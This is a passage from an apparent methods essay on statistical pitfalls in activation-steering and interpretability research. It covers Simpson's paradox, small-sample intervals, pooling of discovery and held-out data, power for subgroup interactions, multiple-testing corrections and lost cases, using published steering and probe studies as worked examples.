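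| Cohort | Gemma | Mistral | Phi | Llama | Qwen | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, minus sign | 39% | 34% | 3% | 35% | 28% | 26% |
| Error, plus sign | 2% | 55% | 3% | 43% | 0% | 14% |
| Correct, minus sign | 59% | 63% | 1% | 95% | 42% | 49% |
| Correct, plus sign | 10% | 79% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 21% |

The pooled rate in the last row is 21%, but the rate is 79% in Mistral and 10% or less in the other four models. Mistral accounts for 42 of the 49 changed signs in that row.

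The third row matters most for anyone who wants to use the method. In Llama, steering changed 35% of the wrong minus signs but 95% of the correct ones. Using it to repair errors would do far more harm than good, especially since Llama already solved 81% of its determinants correctly. The researchers similarly conclude that the direction represents "minus" and not "wrong", so subtracting it removes correct and incorrect minus signs alike.

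### When the total reverses every subgroup

A weighted average can also rank two groups in the opposite order from all of their subgroups, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose a team tests two steering vectors on 100 prompts each, some of them easy to steer and some hard (these figures are invented):

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A | 18 of 20 (90%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
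| Vector B | 64 of 80 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

Vector A is 10 points better on easy prompts and 10 points better on hard ones, but 26 points worse overall, because the team mostly tested it on hard prompts. The difference between the totals has two parts:

$$\hat p_A - \hat p_B = \sum_i w_i^A(\hat p_i^A - \hat p_i^B) + \sum_i (w_i^A - w_i^B)\,\hat p_i^B$$

The first part compares the vectors within each kind of prompt and favours A by 10 points. The second part comes only from the different mix of prompts and is $(0.2 - 0.8) \times 80 + (0.8 - 0.2) \times 20$, or −36 points, for a total of −26. When both vectors get the same mix, the second part is zero, so no reversal is possible.

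The sign-error study contains a real example. Among held-out errors with a minus sign, Llama has a higher flip rate than Mistral on both tasks but a lower one in total:

| | Determinants | Integrals | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 42 of 121 (34.7%) | 13 of 14 (92.9%) | 55 of 135 (40.7%) |
| Mistral | 39 of 114 (34.2%) | 39 of 56 (69.6%) | 78 of 170 (45.9%) |

Integrals are easier to steer, and they make up 33% of Mistral's cases but 10% of Llama's. Within tasks, Llama leads by 2.9 points when the tasks are weighted by Llama's own mix, but the difference in mix lowers its pooled result relative to Mistral's by 8.0 points. None of the three differences between the models is significant at the 5% level, so the data do not establish which model is easier to steer, but they do show that the ranking can depend on the mix of tasks.

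Whether to compare pooled results or subgroups depends on why the mix of subgroups differs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* gives a medical example in which treated patients recover more often than untreated patients overall, but less often among men and among women separately. If doctors gave the treatment mainly to the group that recovers more easily, the higher overall recovery rate reflects their choice of patients, not a benefit of the treatment.

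In the sign-error study, the mix of determinants and integrals depends partly on how many problems the researchers generated. They generated 2,850 determinant problems for Llama and 2,050 for Mistral, but gave both models the same 1,294 integrals. With a third as many determinants and the same flip rates on each task, Llama's overall flip rate would have been about 50%, which is higher than Mistral's. It is therefore better to compare the models within each task. An overall rate would be useful if the mix of problems matched what people actually give the models.

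### An early decision in one model

Separate reporting also uncovered an exception to the claim that models choose the sign late. To locate the choice, the researchers used a method called the logit lens, which turns the activation at each layer into token scores as if it were the model's final one. They looked for the layer where the written sign had its largest lead over the opposite sign, and called the choice late if this layer was in the last quarter of the network. These are the results for determinants, with both batches combined:

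| Model | Errors with a late peak | Correct answers with a late peak |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 83 of 116 (72%) | 60 of 169 (36%) |
| Mistral | 97 of 102 (95%) | 174 of 175 (99%) |
| Phi | 192 of 198 (97%) | 162 of 187 (87%) |
| Llama | 141 of 150 (94%) | 203 of 206 (99%) |
| Qwen | 109 of 137 (80%) | 119 of 139 (86%) |
| **All five** | **622 of 703 (88%)** | **718 of 876 (82%)** |

In the last row, which gives the totals, models usually choose the sign late, and slightly more often when they are wrong, but that difference comes from Gemma. Without Gemma, models choose the sign late in 92% of errors and 93% of correct answers, and three of the five models do so more often when they are correct. A paper with only the last row could have reported the difference as a general finding, and a test on the totals would have found it highly significant.

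Gemma's early peaks come from layers 5 to 13, which seem to copy minus signs from the text the model has just written. In 75 of its 109 early correct answers, the written sign stayed ahead from before the last quarter of the network to the end, so the sign really was settled early. In the other 34, the lead disappeared and returned only in the late layers. On integrals, 94% of Gemma's correct answers were late. The exception is therefore limited to one model on one task, and in a pooled analysis it would have appeared only as a slightly lower average.

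A single cell can also hide a split. In a control experiment, each model solved 48 simple subtractions. The sign Gemma wrote had its largest lead at layer 5 in 25 cases and at the final layer in 21. The average of these layers would be near the middle of the network, where the lead peaked in at most two cases.

The late shares also include only cases where the written sign led by at least 2 logits at the last layer, which excludes 377 of the 1,080 determinant errors. For Qwen, 80% of the errors that met this condition were late, but only 61% of all held-out errors had a peak in about the last quarter.

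### Thirteen out of fourteen

The paper's abstract highlights the strongest cell, in which steering flipped 13 of Llama's 14 held-out integral errors with a minus sign. The usual formula gives an interval of 79% to 106% for this rate, which cannot exceed 100%. The formula assumes that the observed rate is normally distributed around the true rate, an approximation that the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies only for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that such intervals can be unreliable even with 100 data points. In one comparison at that size, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson's method or a Bayesian interval instead.

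Wilson's interval contains every true rate $p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

The difference from the usual formula is that the standard error comes from the candidate rate $p$ and not from the observed rate $\hat p$. If the true rate were 70%, the standard error with 14 cases would be 12.2 points, and the observed 92.9% would be 1.9 standard errors away, so 70% is inside the interval. At 65%, the distance is 2.2 standard errors, so 65% is outside. Several methods that respect the limits of 0% and 100% give similar answers:

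| Method | 95% interval for 13 of 14 |
|---|---|
| Usual formula | 79% to 106% |
| Wilson | 69% to 99% |
| Clopper–Pearson, which uses exact binomial probabilities | 66% to 99.8% |
| Bayesian, with all rates equally likely beforehand | 68% to 98% |

Fourteen cases are enough to show that steering flips most of these errors, but not that it flips 93% of them. That rate is also the highest of ten, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. In the discovery batch, the same intervention flipped 8 of 12 such errors, or 67%. The difference between the batches could easily be due to chance. Pooled, the batches give 21 of 26, or 81%, with an interval of 62% to 91%.

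Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers mark results from fewer than 15 cases as "suggestive only". They apply this rule to their measurements of what individual layers contribute, and a similar rule to some of the steering results for plus signs. The 15-case rule would also cover the cell with 14 cases, but the abstract reports that cell's result, 13 of 14, without any such warning.

A fixed minimum is easy to apply and flags the smallest cells, but it doesn't account for effect size. The result for Llama's integrals is convincing despite the small sample because it is far from the near-zero rate for random directions. A cell with 15 cases passes the rule, even though a rate near 50% would have an interval of about plus or minus 23 points. An interval shows both the size of the effect and its uncertainty.

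The rule also leaves unclear how to interpret a marked result. For one Mistral layer, the average contribution in 11 integral errors with a plus sign was −0.28, with an interval from −0.53 to −0.04. By the researchers' criterion, an interval entirely below zero makes the layer a stamp, but they classify it as indeterminate. For Phi and Llama, which had 8 and 13 cases, they kept the label "amplifier" and added an asterisk. Their bootstrap intervals are probably too narrow for such small samples. With 8 cases, a bootstrap interval is typically about a fifth narrower than one from a t-test.

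### The comparison cases for the strongest cell

To judge whether steering affects only errors, we also need to know what it does to correct answers in the same cell. The paper's main table lists 16 held-out Llama integrals with a minus sign, and 14 of them are the errors in the steering test. The appendix shows that the remaining two were an error excluded from the test and a correct answer, which steering broke. A single case is compatible with steering breaking anywhere from about 3% to 100% of correct answers. The paper's finding that steering broke all 24 correct minus signs therefore depends on 23 discovery cases.

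Correct plus signs are more common, and the abstract reports that steering broke 0 of 72 in Llama. Those 72 cases are determinants (18 from the discovery batch and 54 held-out), whereas the 13 of 14 (93%) are integrals, a difference that a reader could easily miss. On integrals, steering broke 0 of 46 correct plus signs, all held-out. The 95% upper limits on the breakage rate are 4.1% for determinants and 6.3% for integrals, so the conclusion that Llama's correct plus signs usually survive holds for both tasks. On determinants, steering flipped only 35% of the wrong minus signs, and it also flipped 43% of the wrong plus signs.

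### Adding discovery cases to held-out cases

Several of the paper's figures combine the discovery and held-out batches. The researchers argue that this is sound because they put both batches through the same procedure and fixed the direction and layers before any held-out test. The combined cells are larger, and the appendix still gives separate rows for each batch.

The discovery cases helped determine the intervention, so including them could raise the pooled rate. As with probes, picking the layers that look best inflates the result on the cases used to pick them. The risk is smaller here than for an ordinary steering vector because the direction comes from the model's weights, so only the choice of layers could have been fitted to the discovery errors.

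The counts allow a rough check. Nine cells have steering results for errors with a minus sign in both batches (the researchers did not run the test on Llama's discovery determinants):

| | Discovery | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Nine cells added together | 105 of 309 (34.0%) | 147 of 493 (29.8%) |
| Both weighted by the held-out cell sizes | 29.5% | 29.8% |

In the first row, the rate is 4 points higher in the discovery batch, but that batch has a smaller share of Phi's cases. With the same weights for both batches, the difference disappears, so there is no sign that the choice of layers inflated these results overall. The check cannot rule out inflation in individual cells, where many of the samples are tiny.

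For correct answers, the two batches differ much more. Steering broke 4 of 33 correct minus signs in Gemma's discovery determinants (12%), but 70 of 93 in the held-out ones (75%). The pooled rate of 59% matches neither batch and makes steering look less harmful than it was on the held-out problems. The researchers explain that they selected the correct discovery cases to help find the relevant layers, rather than drawing them at random. This undermines their argument that the batches contain the same kinds of cases.

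Adding the discovery cases changed one interpretation, the classification of Mistral. Steering flipped 7 of 18 (39%) of Mistral's held-out determinant errors with a plus sign, which would place it between the stamps and the amplifiers. After including the discovery batch, where steering flipped 14 of 20 (70%), the researchers group Mistral with the amplifiers. Both rates are so uncertain that their intervals overlap, so the pooled estimate is a reasonable summary of all the data. But the held-out batch was meant to be an independent test, and on its own it did not clearly support grouping Mistral with the amplifiers.

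Gemma's held-out batch may not have been independent. According to one appendix, the two steered layers, 58 and 60, were fixed in advance, but according to another, the fixed layers were 55 and 58, and the held-out data later favored 58 and 60. If the second account is right, the held-out cases helped to choose the layers, and the discovery batch is the better check. Its flip rates for errors with a minus sign, 37% on determinants and 55% on integrals, are close to the held-out rates of 41% and 54%.

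The safest way to combine the batches is to report the held-out result first and the pooled one second, with both counts. For the errors, pooling then adds some precision at little risk. For Gemma's correct answers, no pooled figure is useful, because the batches sample different populations. (Partial pooling, which the next section covers, is a compromise between separate and combined estimates.)

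### Twenty-three of 29 predictions

Before testing each model's held-out cases, the researchers recorded six predictions for that model, such as that the sign would emerge late or that steering would flip errors. They later withdrew the pass mark for one of the predictions about Gemma, before any measurement. They count 23 of the remaining 29 as confirmed.

This total also pools results from five models. All six predictions succeeded for Phi and for Llama, five of six for Mistral and for Qwen, and one of five for Gemma. The predictions also differed between models. For Phi, the steering prediction was that at most 10% of errors would flip, while for Mistral it was that at least 20% would flip on determinants and 40% on integrals, so success on this test means opposite results for the two models. For Llama, the researchers added the steering test after recording the predictions, and they label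 it exploratory but include it in the 23.

Pooling also affected the scoring of individual predictions. Phi and Mistral both reached their pass marks for late decisions on determinants but narrowly missed them on integrals, where Phi had 92.2% against a mark of 95% and Mistral had 55.7% against 60%. The researchers counted Phi's prediction as confirmed, because the plan for Phi specified a verdict on the pooled data, and Mistral's as a near miss.

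The 29 predictions are also not independent tests, because the predictions for each model mostly use the same held-out solutions and the same few layers. One bad choice can therefore affect several of them. The researchers attribute all four of Gemma's near misses to the layers they had fixed in advance, so a single decision may account for four of the six failures.

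## Planning and reporting a design with several subgroups

Cell sizes in the sign-error study depended partly on how often each model failed, and several cells ended up too small to support the claims based on them. Researchers who can write more prompts can instead start from the claim they want to make and calculate how many prompts each cell needs.

### From the question to the cell size

Suppose a team expects a steering vector to raise a model's refusal rate on some kind of request from 30% to 50%. It wants 80% power at the 5% significance level. If the team runs each prompt only once, either with or without the vector, each of the two cells needs

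$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

prompts. Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two rates, $z_\alpha = 1.96$ comes from the significance level and $z_\beta = 0.84$ from the power. This gives $7.84 \times (0.21 + 0.25)/0.04$, or about 91 prompts per cell and 182 in total.

The team could also run every prompt both with and without the vector. Let $b$ be the share of prompts on which the model refuses only with the vector, and $c$ the share on which it refuses only without it. The number of prompts is then

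$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,b + c - (b-c)^2\,]}{(b-c)^2}$$

If 25% of prompts change towards refusal and 5% change away from it, the team needs $7.84 \times (0.30 - 0.04)/0.04$, or about 51 prompts. (Both formulas are approximations. Slightly more careful versions give 93 per cell and 57 pairs, so it is sensible to add a few.)

The saving depends on how many answers change in the unwanted direction. All three rows below describe a rise from 30% to 50%:

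| Change towards refusal | Change away from refusal | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 32 |
| 25% | 5% | 51 |
| 35% | 15% | 91 |

Even when the two answers to a prompt are unrelated, as in the last row, the team needs only half as many prompts as with separate cells, because each prompt serves both conditions. Braun and colleagues found that steering often moves individual prompts the wrong way, so planning on the first row would be unwise. All these figures assume one answer per prompt. With repeated answers, the team has to allow for the design effect.

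The comparison cell should differ from the treated cell only in the intervention. Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, tested whether steering could replace a writing task that psychologists use to induce a feeling. A model played 100 personas based on real survey participants. On a 7-point scale, the personas reported an average fatigue of 2.21 after writing about an event they had controlled, 2.64 after writing about an event they had not controlled, and 2.65 with no writing task and no steering. Comparing steered answers with the 2.21 would have attributed to the steering vector a change that came from dropping the task. Fan avoided this by adding a cell with the same shortened prompt and no vector.

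### What a claim about two subgroups costs

Now suppose the team also wants to claim that the vector works better on medical requests than on legal ones. This claim is about a difference between two differences, which statisticians call an interaction:

$$(p_{1}^{\text{med}} - p_{0}^{\text{med}}) - (p_{1}^{\text{legal}} - p_{0}^{\text{legal}})$$

It involves four cells, and the uncertainty of all four adds up. If the variances are about the same as before, the number of prompts per cell is

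$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \times 2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two effects. If it is 20 points, as large as the effect itself, each cell needs about 181 prompts. The total is 724, four times the original 182, because there are twice as many cells and each needs twice as many prompts. If the effects differ by only 10 points, each cell needs about 722 prompts and the total is sixteen times the original. Pairing lowers the numbers but not the ratio. With the 25% and 5% from before, a 20-point difference takes about 102 prompts per subgroup, or 204 in total.

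In general, the total sample size grows by a factor of $4/r^2$, where $r$ is the size of the interaction divided by the size of the overall effect. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes the same ratio and notes that a trial is generally large enough when $r = 2$, which agrees with the formula because the factor is then 1.

These totals assume equal subgroups. If one subgroup makes up a share $q$ of the prompts, the total grows by a further factor of $1/[4q(1-q)]$. With 90% medical and 10% legal requests, detecting a 20-point difference takes about 2,000 prompts instead of 724.

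Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, simulated clinical trials with 80% power to detect the overall effect. These trials had only 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size and needed four times as many patients to reach 80%. The team's original 182 prompts, divided equally among the four cells, would also give 29% power.

Researchers still overestimate their power to detect differences between subgroup effects. The protocol for an infertility trial, *Gonadotropin therapy in idiopathic hypogonadal non-obstructive azoospermia (APHRODITE Groups 3–4)*, sets a sample size of about 860 participants, enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 40% to 50% with 80% power. The researchers also expect "sufficient power" to detect a 10-point difference between the effects in two patient groups. By the formula above, the power to detect that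 difference is about 32% if the groups are equal in size, and the trial would need roughly 3,100 participants to reach 80%.

### Significant in one subgroup but not in the other

Many researchers skip the interaction and test each subgroup separately. In this invented example, there are 46 prompts in each cell:

| | Without vector | With vector | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical requests | 14 of 46 (30%) | 24 of 46 (52%) | 22 points | 0.03 |
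| Legal requests | 14 of 46 (30%) | 20 of 46 (43%) | 13 points | 0.19 |
| Medical minus legal | | | 9 points | 0.54 |

Only the last row compares the vector's effects on medical and legal requests, and its 95% interval runs from −19 to 36 points. The data are compatible with a much larger effect on medical requests, no difference, or a larger effect on legal ones. They do not establish that the vector works on medical requests but not on legal ones.

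Separate tests often give this misleading pattern. Suppose the vector really raises refusals from 30% to 50% on both kinds of request. With 46 prompts per cell, each subgroup's test has about 52% power, so exactly one of the two is significant in about half of such experiments. In simulations by Brookes and colleagues, 7% to 64% of cases showed a significant effect in only one subgroup, depending on the trial's characteristics.

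*Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* makes the same objection to claims that a cancer treatment works only in certain patients, and recommends confidence intervals and a test of the interaction. Researchers have been slow to adopt that test. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* cites four reviews of trials from between 1985 and 2006, in which the share of trials that reported an interaction test ranged from 6% to 43%, with no steady rise over time.

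If an interaction test has 29% power, a non-significant result is weak evidence that the subgroups respond alike. The confidence interval for the difference between their effects is more useful than a p-value because it shows how large that difference could plausibly be.

### Many cells and many tests

A design with three models, two tasks and four steering strengths has 24 combinations. If the team tests the vector separately in each one, and the vector has no effect anywhere, the chance of at least one significant result is

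$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 0.71$$

if the tests are independent. Tests that share prompts or models usually overlap, which tends to lower this figure, but it remains far above 5%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 24 tests then has to reach 0.2%, so the team needs about 177 prompts per cell instead of 91 to keep 80% power. The Holm correction, which Nadaf used, is never less powerful than Bonferroni, because it multiplies only the smallest p-value by 24. It multiplies the next smallest by 23, and so on, and stops at the first result that is no longer significant.

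Fan applied Holm's method to all 39 comparisons in each half of the study and published the full list. One steering result had a p-value of 0.0056, which would look convincing if it were the only comparison, but its adjusted p-value was 0.067.

When researchers screen many components, they may prefer to limit the expected share of false findings among those they report. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) did this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a study of why parts of a model seem to compensate when researchers disable another part. They tested 81 directions in four models, and 68 responded reliably to changes in the disabled part. Their limit was 5%, so about three of the 68 could be false.

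A team can also avoid most of the correction by naming one main comparison before the experiment and treating the other 23 as exploratory. *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials* recommends planning only a few subgroups and choosing them for strong prior reasons. Corrections don't help much if the researcher chose the subgroups by looking at the results. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, warn that small groups are hard to estimate and easy to find by chance, so testing a group on the same data that suggested it overstates the evidence.

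### Partial pooling

Between analysing each cell alone and merging them all, there is a compromise called partial pooling. A hierarchical model assumes that the true effects in the cells vary around a common average $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\tau$. If cell $i$ has an observed effect of $y_i$ with standard error $s_i$, its partially pooled estimate is

$$\hat\theta_i = w_i\,y_i + (1-w_i)\,\mu, \qquad w_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_i^2}$$

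Cells with little data have large standard errors, so their estimates move furthest towards the average. Suppose the average effect is 20 points, $\tau$ is 8 points, and three cells of different sizes all show an effect of 40 points:

| Prompts per condition | Separate estimate | Weight on the cell's own data | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 ± 38 | 14% | 23 ± 14 |
| 46 | 40 ± 20 | 39% | 28 ± 12 |
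| 184 | 40 ± 10 | 72% | 34 ± 8 |

This protects against taking the most extreme of many small cells at face value. But the interval in the top row is narrow almost entirely because of the other cells. That is justified only if the small cell is similar to them, and 12 prompts are too few to tell. A model that behaves quite differently, as Phi did among the sign-error cells, would look more typical than it is if it had few cases. The intervals also treat $\mu$ and $\tau$ as known, although $\tau$ is very uncertain with only four or five models.

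Bi and colleagues describe a trade-off in which too much pooling biases the estimates and too little makes them unstable. Since the pooled estimates depend on the statistical model's assumptions, a paper should report the separate estimates next to them.

### When to merge cells

Merging cells completely is reasonable if the claim doesn't depend on the distinction between them. A team that wrote half of its medical prompts in March and half in April can combine them if it wrote them the same way. It can also merge medical and legal requests if it wants the average effect over both and can justify the proportions, but it should calculate the effect within each kind of request and average the results with weights fixed in advance. This prevents a difference in the mix of prompts from appearing as an effect of the vector.

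A non-significant interaction is a poor reason to merge subgroups, because the test often misses real differences between them. Merging after seeing the results is worse, because the team can choose the combination that reaches significance.

Pooling can also hide a real effect when many measurements share one intervention. Xu, Chen and Li (2026), in *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification*, studied world models, which predict how a scene will change under a sequence of actions. To test whether the actions matter, they compared how well a model predicts the outcome from the real actions and from randomly redrawn ones. The obvious method adds the scores of all pixels in a frame, so if the model makes the same small error about the actions in every pixel, the sum multiplies that error by the number of pixels.

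In a simulated world where the actions did matter, the median logarithm of the evidence for an effect should have been positive, but it fell from −17.3 with frames of 64 pixels to −6,832 with frames of 4,096. On a published model of three Atari games, the pooled test detected the actions in 0 of 96 episodes. A version that scaled down the sum by several fixed factors and averaged the resulting evidence detected them in all 96.

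Simple summing sometimes works. On video of a real robot, it detected the actions in 143 of 159 recordings, compared with 155 for the scaled version. Xu and colleagues did not test language models, but an answer from a steered model has a similar structure, because one vector acts on every token. A pooled score is therefore worth testing on simulated data with a known effect before anyone relies on it.

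### Lost cases

Strong interventions often break the model's output, and then the cells shrink. Fan steered the 100 personas at four strengths and had another model extract their questionnaire answers. These are the numbers of personas with usable answers, after one or two retries for failures:

| Steering strength | Gratitude | Lack of control |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 97 |
| Moderate | 100 | 93 |
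| High | 97 | 91 |
| Extreme | 72 | 77 |

A team can easily make up for the lost precision by starting with more prompts. If 28% of cases will fail and the team needs 91 usable prompts, it should start with 127. Selection bias is harder to fix. The remaining personas may be those on which the vector had the least effect, so that the model could still fill in a questionnaire, and adding more personas would not remove this bias.

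Researchers can judge how much missing scores matter by filling them in with the lowest and highest possible values. At the highest strength, the 72 surviving gratitude personas averaged 6.19 on a scale from 1 to 7. The average for all 100 would be 4.7 if the other 28 had all scored 1, and 6.4 if they had all scored 7. The writing task produced 4.85, so Fan's finding that extreme steering exceeds the writing task would fail only if almost every missing score were near the minimum.

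For lack of control, where lower scores mean less sense of control, the 77 survivors averaged 2.39. The same calculation gives a range of 2.1 to 3.5, which is below the writing task's 3.90 throughout. That conclusion holds whatever the missing personas would have answered. (If a broken answer has no meaningful score at all, the failure rate of 23% or 28% is a result in its own right.)

Excluding items before the intervention is less of a problem, but it narrows the claim. Ahmad and colleagues kept a fact only if the model correctly classified both a true and a false version of it. Their main experiments used 478 to 598 of 1,208 facts, depending on the model. The results therefore describe facts that the model gets right.

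### Rules fixed in advance

A team can decide before the experiment how many cases it needs to draw any conclusion. Sion (2026) did this in *Before the Choice*, a study of how a model chooses between two routes through a small graph described in text. The study tested whether a probe could identify a point on the unchosen route from the activation just before the answer. Sion would count the result as insufficient if there were fewer than 180 usable pairs of graphs or fewer than 100 families, where a family contains all the variants of one graph.

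The model processed 4,800 graphs. Sion excluded 9 tied choices, 1,000 wrong choices and 359 graphs that the probe could not handle. The main test used only one type of pair from the remaining graphs. This left 293 pairs from 200 families, which was enough to meet the rule. The probe was right on both graphs of a pair 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a simple baseline that used features of the text and the model's choice.

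A minimum count does not show how small an effect the test could detect. The control trained on shuffled labels also scored 2.0%, and the published interval for the difference was −2.1 to 2.0 points, which implies a minimum detectable effect of roughly 3 points. The rule was strict enough in this case, but a team should calculate the minimum detectable effect before choosing the count.

Choosing the chance rate needs the same care. In a later experiment, the correct answer switched between the two graphs of a pair. Sion had planned to compare the share of pairs with two correct answers to 25%, the rate for two independent coin flips. But a probe with no information about the correct answers gets both right half of the time if it always gives opposite answers for the two graphs. In simulations of such a probe, the planned test gave a false positive every time, so Sion replaced it before collecting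 the data.

### When to call a result inconclusive

The first run of that later experiment gave an accuracy of 47.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Sion classified this main result as inconclusive, rather than concluding that the information was missing from the activations, because the same kind of probe had also failed a positive control, a test on something it should have found easily. In that test, the probe identified a label on the chosen route in 39.9% of cases, below the 80% that Sion had required in advance.

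With more training data, the probe passed the control at 88.6%. Its accuracy on the unchosen route was 52.1%, with an interval from 48.0% to 55.7%. Sion considered a further test with about 600 new families but did not run it, having estimated its power at only 35% if the true advantage was 2 points. By the same estimate, 80% power would require about 1,900 families.

A result is inconclusive when the interval includes both zero and effects large enough to matter. If the interval contains only effects too small to matter, the experiment has shown that any effect is negligible. To claim this, researchers must define "negligible" beforehand.

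One of Fan's comparisons comes close to this. On one gratitude measure, weak steering and the writing task gave nearly the same result ($p = 0.71$). Fan notes that this is not evidence of equivalence and that the study did not test for it. The published figures give an interval for the difference of about −0.16 to 0.24 standard deviations, while the effect of the writing task was 0.66. If Fan had set an equivalence limit of 0.25 in advance, the data would have supported a claim of approximate equivalence.

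### What to report for a small subgroup

Readers can judge a small subgroup only if they can find its size. Ahmad and colleagues collected the sample sizes from their appendix in one table because it was hard to see which comparisons used the full data when the numbers were scattered across captions. The sizes range from 50 to 598 prompt pairs. However, their finding that a model's weights predict how strongly its parts are coupled rests on 81 directions in four models, not on prompt pairs. A table of sample sizes should therefore name the independent unit for each claim.

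Each estimate also needs a note on whether its subgroup had adequate power, especially when readers will look for the largest estimate. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care across 158 groups of patients. Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest score for harmful disagreement between the models, 0.307, but Adu Bonsu reported the group as underpowered and did not give it high priority. Heart patients of all ages had a lower score, 0.193, but were the only group with both a statistically clear disagreement and adequate power.

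The table below shows a suitable way to report two small samples. One column describes an invented steering experiment, and the other uses Sion's figures for the unchosen route.

| | Invented steering experiment | Sion's unchosen routes |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Steering raises refusals of medical requests in model B | Activations reveal how the unchosen route continues |
| Planned? | No, the team added the subgroup later | Exploratory, after a planned test of the probe |
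| Independent units | 12 prompts | 141 families of graphs |
| Generations | 120, five per prompt in each condition | None sampled, one activation per graph |
| Exclusions | 4 of 16 prompts, unreadable when steered | 59 of 200 families had no usable pair |
| Result | 19 of 60 refusals without steering, 27 of 60 with it | 52.1% correct, where guessing gives 50% |
| Effect and 95% interval | 13 points (−12 to 39) | 2.1 points (−2.0 to 5.7) |
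| Minimum detectable effect | about 36 points (the team wanted to detect 20) | about 5.5 points |
| Compared with another subgroup | 9 points less than model A (−36 to 18) | No matched comparison |
| Conclusion | Inconclusive | Inconclusive for small effects, large ones unlikely |

The interval in the steering column is based on the 12 per-prompt differences, not the 120 generations. In this example, those differences have a standard deviation of 40 points.

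The minimum detectable effect should come from the sample size and the variation in the data, never from the observed effect. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* requires this for power calculations done after an experiment. A calculation based on the observed effect only restates the p-value. For example, a result with a p-value of 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%.

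### Do power calculations rest on guesses?

The main objection to all this planning is that it requires numbers nobody knows yet. The required sample is also very sensitive to them:

| Expected change | Prompts per cell |
|---|---|
| 30% to 40% | 353 |
| 30% to 45% | 160 |
| 30% to 50% | 91 |
| 30% to 60% | 40 |

A pilot experiment often makes the guess about the effect size worse, because significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate the effect. Suppose the true change is from 30% to 50%, but the pilot shows a change from 30% to 60%. The team then collects 40 prompts per cell and has a power of about 46% instead of the planned 80%.

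This objection is weaker if the team plans for the smallest effect that would matter to it rather than the effect it expects. The team has to judge that size from the purpose of the experiment. If nobody would use a steering vector that raises refusals by less than 20 points, 91 prompts per cell is enough even if the true effect is larger. The baseline rate and the share of answers that change are still guesses, but a pilot can estimate them without testing the effect. When prompts are easy to run, the team can also collect data until a sequential interval, like those for circuits, is narrow enough.

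### The use of small studies

Another objection is that strict rules would discourage small exploratory studies, which are often where ideas come from. Some questions don't need many cases. Fan used three personas to choose the steering strengths, and the first one was enough to show that the output broke down at a strength of 4.5. (The three personas also stayed in the main sample, so the strength at which steering matched the writing task is only approximate, as Fan acknowledges.)

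Exploratory work can also show that a planned experiment would be uninformative. After the first probe failed, Sion explored the development data and found a better probe, which was right on both graphs in 68.8% of pairs. But a control that identified the point on the chosen route and then picked the only other candidate reached 81.8%. The task could not distinguish knowledge of the unchosen route from elimination, so Sion suspended the planned confirmation and designed a new task.

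Small studies do harm mainly when researchers present them as confirmation, or when only those with significant results are published. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform where researchers could find replications, negative results and partial results that don't fit into papers, and develop shared guidelines for checking experiments. The paper cites a biology standard that specifies the minimum information to report about gene-expression experiments.

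In their draft guidelines, Lan and colleagues tell researchers to test on random or complete data, report negative cases and run the method on baselines where it should find nothing. These instructions are general and set no minimum sample sizes. Lan and colleagues prefer minimal requirements to strict ones, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. A fixed minimum such as 91 prompts per cell can do the same, because the number is right for one effect size but not for most others.

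Complete reporting would also let researchers combine small studies. If four teams each ran the original 182-prompt design on the same two subgroups, each would have only 29% power to detect a 20-point difference in effect between the subgroups. Together they would have about 182 prompts per cell and 80% power, if the difference is the same in all four experiments. Pooling the data this way requires every team to publish the counts for all four cells, even if it found no significant effect.
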